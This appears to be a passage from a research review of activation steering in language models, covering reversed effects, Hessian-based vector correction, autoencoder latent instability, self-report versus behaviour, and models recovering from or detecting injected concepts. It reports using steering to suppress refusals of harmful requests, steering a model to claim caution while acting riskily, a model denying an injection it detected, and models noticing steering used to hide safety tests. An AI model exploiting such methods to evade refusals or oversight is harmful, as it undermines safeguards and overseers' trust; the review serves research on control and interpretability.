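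There is no good evidence yet that either method is more selective in general. A convincing test could build on the procedure in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026). The paper chooses steering strengths for contrastive activation addition that keep lost capability within a limit, then confirms them on separate data. It also compares each vector with controls, including some that disturb the model's unrelated predictions by the same amount. The same procedure could be applied to a well-chosen latent and to a difference in means computed from many examples. This would show which produces more of the concept for the same damage.

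## Effects that vary, reverse or are resisted

An edit's average effect doesn't show how much the effect varies between prompts. If a steering vector strengthens a behaviour on two thirds of prompts and weakens it on the rest, the average will probably still show a gain. Until 2024, most tests of steering reported only averages.

### Steerability, one input at a time

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each input separately. They took 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about personas and behaviours, and built a vector for each set by contrastive activation addition. They steered two models of the time, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength they recorded

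m = (score of the answer that shows the behaviour) − (score of the other answer)

where the scores are the model's outputs before it converts them to probabilities. The steerability of a question is the slope of the best-fitting line through its seven values of m.

Suppose that as the strength goes from −1 to 1, m rises from −2 to 2 on one question and falls from 1 to −1 on another. The slopes are 2 and −1. Their average, 0.5, looks like a modest success, although the vector moves m in the wrong direction on the second question.

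Real slopes varied widely in every dataset, and some were always negative, meaning that the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. In several datasets, this happened on almost half of the questions. Many of these datasets had a median slope near zero, so the vector had little effect on average, and some had two clusters of questions that responded in opposite ways. A negative slope doesn't always mean that the model changed its answer, because m can fall without crossing zero.

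Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. Vectors often worked better when the answer that showed the behaviour was labelled with a particular letter, which differed between datasets, or was "Yes" rather than "No". A vector could produce this pattern by raising the score of "A", although Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when they built the vectors, which should have averaged out most of that effect.

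Tan and colleagues found that vectors that worked well usually kept working after a change to the system prompt or an added instruction, though less well on average. The same datasets also tended to be steerable in both models, which suggests that the concept and its examples affect steerability more than the model does. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 36 datasets and found that the differences between paired activations were more similar in direction in the more steerable ones, so the vector's direction stabilized after fewer examples. An operator could therefore check early for unreliable steering by building a vector from each half of the data and comparing their directions.

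All of this evidence comes from steering vectors. The effects of editing latents also vary between prompts, as Louapre's Eiffel Tower tests showed, but no study seems to have counted reversals for latents on a similar scale.

### Sharp directions

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, blame many of these failures on a small part of the vector. They start with a loss that is low when steering works:

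L(v) = average over prompts of −log P(y), computed with h + αv in place of h

Here y is a first token that signals the behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the entries of v:

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L / ∂vᵢ∂vⱼ

The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue λ measures how strongly the loss curves along its eigenvector. Moving v a distance t along an eigenvector changes the loss by about gt + ½λt², where g is the slope in that direction. If t is 0.1, the ½λt² term is 0.5 when λ = 100 and only 0.0005 when λ = 0.1. Directions with large eigenvalues, positive or negative, are called sharp, and a small change along them can have a large effect.

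The correction is to subtract the vector's components along the 15 sharpest directions:

v' = v − Σ (v·eᵢ)eᵢ

This is directional ablation applied to the steering vector instead of the activation. The sharp components typically held 1–5% of the vector's squared length, so the cosine between the old and new vectors was at least √0.95, or about 0.97. That 1–5% share is still more than chance would give, since fifteen random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would hold about 0.4%.

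Azizi and colleagues tested the correction on text written by three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It beat the original vector in all 25 combinations of task, model and layer. The clearest results were for vectors meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. The ranges cover different layers:

| Model | No edit | Original vector | Corrected vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% refused | 36–44% | 88–98% |
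| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% refused | 24–52% | 74–76% |

The original vectors weakened the behaviour they were built to strengthen. Subtracting the vectors instead of adding them helped, but the corrected vectors still produced 23 to 38 percentage points more refusals.

Part of the gain may come from the correction making the edit weaker. On Llama, the correction reduced the divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions to between a quarter and a third of its uncorrected value, and a lower steering strength would also reduce it. A weaker edit could explain the results on sycophancy, where the corrected vector mainly did less harm to the model's honesty, but it can't explain refusal rates above those of the unedited model.

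The evidence that sharp directions reverse behaviour is weaker. Azizi and colleagues steered with only the sharp part of each vector and counted a reversal whenever the target token was less likely than an opposing one. This happened on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the condition, but random directions gave 60–86% in most conditions. The measure doesn't compare the result with the unedited model, so an input counts as a reversal even if the model already preferred the opposing token and the edit did nothing.

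The correction makes steering more effective for any purpose. When Azizi and colleagues subtracted the vectors to stop Qwen refusing, the corrected vector prevented refusal on 80% of harmful requests, compared with 68% for the original. They point out that the same calculation would work for a decoder direction, but these results are for steering vectors. Finding the sharp directions takes under two minutes per layer on one graphics card, so testing the correction on latents would take little compute.

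### One direction, four tasks

Curvature matters because the later layers are not linear. In an extreme demonstration of this, Hewitt trained one vector that steers for four tasks and two vectors whose sum steers for an unrelated third. He used these results to challenge two claims that Chris Olah of Anthropic made in 2024, that the length along a direction represents a concept's intensity and that adding directions combines their concepts.

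It isn't hard to see how a network could behave this way. Let x be the strength along a single direction, and suppose later layers compute

task A = ReLU(x − 2) − 2·ReLU(x − 4) + ReLU(x − 6)

task B = ReLU(x − 6)

Raising the edit's strength from 4 to 8 lowers A from 2 to 0 and raises B from 0 to 2, replacing one task with another.

Adding two steering vectors can fail in a similar way. Suppose the vectors are (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the later layers respond to an edit (x, y) with ReLU(x − y) for the first task, ReLU(y − x) for the second and ReLU(x + y − 4) for a third. Each vector alone activates only its own task, with a value of 3. Their sum, (3, 3), gives values of 0, 0 and 2, so it activates only the third task.

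Hewitt asks those who object that such vectors are unnatural to define naturalness, and he accepts that someone may find a definition that excludes his examples. He also accepts that some directions may be truly linear, since his results show only that not all are.

The objection has some merit as a claim about what models represent, but it is less useful to an operator, who cannot yet tell which directions will work well at a new strength or in a new combination without trying them.

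No one seems to have published this test for decoder directions. It would be more informative there, because an operator can't tune a decoder direction to produce the surprise. The closest evidence comes from Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's steering grids, where subtracting three latents together sometimes damaged the text in ways that subtracting any one of them did not. The edits failed to compose in those cases, but they didn't switch the model cleanly to another task.

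### Many directions for one concept

Steering with latents is harder to trust because different autoencoders can find different ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two autoencoders to maximize the average similarity between partners. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with cosines of at least 0.7.

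By this test, two autoencoders for Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 latents, had 42% of their latents in common. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in the other eight. The shared fraction was lower for larger autoencoders and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK ones.

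A latent that appears in only one autoencoder can still be easy to describe. One such latent was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest partner in the other autoencoder was active on fragments of words. Whether someone who wanted to steer with that concept found it would have depended on which autoencoder they happened to use. Users of a public collection such as Gemma Scope may not notice this problem because, according to Google DeepMind's researchers, all of its autoencoders started from the same random seed.

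The missing latents may matter less than we would expect from these numbers. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent's decoder direction reappeared. The average rate was about 75%, with most latents reappearing either almost always or almost never. That average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the test is easier because it ignores the encoder, and the autoencoders were smaller.

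Removing stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. Unstable latents tended to respond to surface details. Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

The unstable latents differed between autoencoders, but each autoencoder's set covered much the same region of activation space. Different sets of directions can span the same region, and each autoencoder learns only one set. An unstable latent is therefore partly an accident of training, even if the region it belongs to is real. An operator could avoid such latents by training several autoencoders and using only directions that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new autoencoders from recurring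 directions and lost almost no explained variance, but they didn't test whether these directions steer better. Jedryszek and Crook's weight penalty increased both agreement between runs and success at steering, which is consistent with recurring directions being better for steering.

In 2024 the researcher jacob g w found that several different steering vectors in one language model can trigger very similar behaviour.

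A steering vector and a latent for the same concept seldom match. If they represented the concept in the same way, breaking the vector down into latents should return that latent. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested this for 950 concepts, using four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The concept's own latent was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was no better than chance. Wrong labels could explain some of these failures, and so could the decomposition, because Mayne and colleagues had shown that an encoder gives misleading lists of latents for steering vectors. Still, 0.4% is so low that it would be unwise to assume that a vector and a latent with the same name are interchangeable.

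### What a model says and what it does

If several directions can represent something like "risk-taking", they may also have different effects. In many tests of steering, including Tan and colleagues', the model picks an answer about itself without carrying out a task. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether a vector that changes such answers also changes the model's choices in a task.

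Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters completed two gambling tasks that psychologists use on people. In one task the player turns over cards, and in the other the player pumps up a balloon. Each further card or pump earns more but risks losing everything. The models also answered two questionnaires, one on general personality and the other on willingness to take risks.

The researchers built steering vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups. They used instructions to take or avoid risk in a task, the model's own cautious and bold choices, descriptions of risk-taking people, and broad personality profiles that never mention risk. They applied each vector at the same layers and strength during the tasks and the questionnaires. The table gives median effects in multiples of the typical variation among random directions, where anything below about 3.5 counts as no effect:

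| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors built from descriptions or profiles changed what the models said about themselves in 31 of 40 tests, but changed their choices in none of 40. Stronger edits didn't close this gap. Vectors built from the models' own choices changed their choices but not what they said about themselves.

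Only task instructions seemed to affect both, but one told the model to flip as many cards as possible, so a vector built from it may mainly represent large quantities. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed 12 directions for such cues, the vectors built from instructions kept only 32% of their effect on choices, while those built from the model's own choices kept 74%. The choice-based vectors don't seem to represent risk in general either, because a vector built from one gambling task kept only 7% of its effect when applied to the other.

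The directions that changed choices were nearly perpendicular to those that changed answers, so the researchers could add one of each:

v = (1 − β)B ± βS

B changes behaviour, S changes self-description, and β sets the balance between them before the result is rescaled. With a plus sign, the model's choices and its answers about itself moved the same way in 91% of cases, while with a minus sign they moved in opposite directions in 77.4%. A model could therefore be steered to describe itself as cautious while taking more risk. Adding the vectors had roughly the expected effect, unlike in Hewitt's experiment, where training had produced a pair whose sum would not.

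Kocielnik and colleagues measured behaviour in single decisions, using the probabilities of the possible answers. A longer task might connect self-description and action more closely, since the model's earlier statements would be part of its input. The experiments also didn't include latents. A latent found through texts that describe a trait could easily have the same weakness as a vector built from such texts, and only a test on actual choices would show this.

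### Returning to the question

Effects also vary because some models correct themselves while an edit is still active. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* measures how often this happens. The researchers asked five models 38 questions about everyday and technical subjects, and added the decoder direction of an unrelated latent at every token of the answer. For each latent, they chose a strength at which a judge scored the model's first attempts 30 out of 100 on average.

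In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked how to calculate probabilities while being steered towards human body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray reference to optics.

When steered, Llama 3.3 70B restarted 7.4% of its answers. Restarting improved 3.8% of all its answers, compared with fewer than 1% for the other four models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The measure counts only explicit restarts, so it misses cases where a model drifts back to the topic without comment. Because only one model stands out, it is also unclear whether size, training or design is responsible.

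Resistance also occurred when the researchers steered the same model with contrastive vectors built from Wikipedia text, with 3.6% of answers recovering. The edits with latents were ordinary steering too, since the researchers added decoder directions from a layer-50 autoencoder at layer 33 of the 70-billion-parameter model.

Off-topic text is enough to prompt a restart, even if the model doesn't detect the edit. The researchers gave the unedited model the off-topic beginnings of steered answers as the start of its own answer. It restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. The steered model restarted in 2–3% of cases and about half of its restarts succeeded, so the edit makes correcting harder.

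The model's behavior after the restart is less clear. Steered text scored 8.7 for relevance with no on-topic text before it, 30.4 after on-topic text from the unedited model, and 54.5 after the model's own corrections. A correction may help the model resist the edit. But part of the gap may come from selection, because the corrections came from episodes in which the model had recovered, while the other continuations were not selected for success.

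The researchers found 26 latents that behaved differently depending on whether an answer matched its question. Setting them to zero reduced the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing similar random latents gave 4.2%. This suggests that the 26 latents contribute to recovery, though most recoveries still occurred without them.

A prompt had a larger effect. When the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, it restarted in 31.7% of answers and recovered in 14.8%. Finetuning the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

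### Reporting an injected concept

A model that recovers from an edit may only be responding to a mistake it can read in its own text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could report an edit before it affected their text. For each of 50 words, he recorded a model's activations on "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added the resulting vector, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

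An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, named the concept correctly and stayed coherent. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in these tests, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. The vectors didn't make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

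Most trials failed. In one, with "ocean" injected, the model denied noticing anything and then added that the ocean remained calm. In another, with "amphitheaters" injected at a later layer, it denied an injection, accidentally used the word, and then corrected itself. This correction resembles Llama's recoveries, in which the model reacts to text it has already written. At higher strengths, the injected concept dominated the answer.

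Random vectors also triggered reports in 9 of 100 trials, but only when the vectors were much longer. A model may therefore be detecting, in part, that its activations are unusual. The model also described its supposed experience in detail, but Lindsey warns that it may have invented everything except the detection and the name of the concept.

A model can detect an injected concept but deny it when asked. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied that anything had been injected, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in its residual stream, though these signs faded in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, the rate at which the model reported injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false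 alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

Training increases detection further. *Steering Awareness* (2025) finetuned seven models to report steering vectors, and the best result was 95.5% detection on concepts that weren't in the training data, with no false alarms. Detection carried over to other kinds of vector to the extent that their directions were similar to those used in training. A decoder direction might therefore be easy or hard to detect, depending on how similar it is to the training vectors.

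Detecting an edit didn't help the models resist it. On a set of factual questions, the finetuned models were 4 to 25 percentage points more susceptible to steering than before finetuning. This matters for safety tests, where researchers sometimes steer a model to keep it from detecting that it is being tested. If the model can detect the steering, the edit may itself be a clue that a test is under way, even if the model can't resist it.

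### Will steering keep working?

The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026) argues that these abilities could eventually make simple steering useless. Steering works only when the edit is strong enough that the model doesn't recover from it but weak enough that the text stays coherent. If more capable models recover from stronger edits, but their text becomes incoherent at the same strength as before, this usable range will shrink and may disappear.

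To test this, the post's author had Claude ask Gemma 3 models of several sizes what type of bird a caracara is, while steering them towards "owl" instead of the correct answer, "falcon". The steering vector was the difference between a model's activations on "owl" and on "hawk" at the end of the same sentence. At each strength, Claude measured how often the answer mentioned owls and how much the model's score fell on five simple coding problems. The smaller models gave the false answer at strengths that left their coding mostly intact, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave it.

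The author repeated the test on the three smaller models with questions about geography and the planets. The usable range was again narrower in larger models, though the planet question was surprisingly easy to steer.

This is weak evidence for a general trend. Each vector came from a single pair of words, which is the simplest and noisiest method, and the coding test had only five problems. The owl vector also pushed against "hawk" rather than the correct answer. In the comments on the post, the author says that false facts are probably harder to steer towards than other goals, and suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly. If so, the experiment shows how hard it is to override a fact the model has stored, but is weaker evidence of whether the model resists steering towards a tone or topic.

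One commenter objected that better steering methods could keep pace with larger models. The author replied that this would still be worse, because safety measures based on steering would then depend on someone always finding the next method. The post suggests editing autoencoder latents as one option that might last longer, but its experiments don't test this. The results from Llama 3.3 70B offer little support for the idea, since the model recovered from decoder directions about as often as from contrastive vectors. They also suggest that the problem isn't urgent in models like that one, where more than 96% of steered answers showed no successful explicit recovery.
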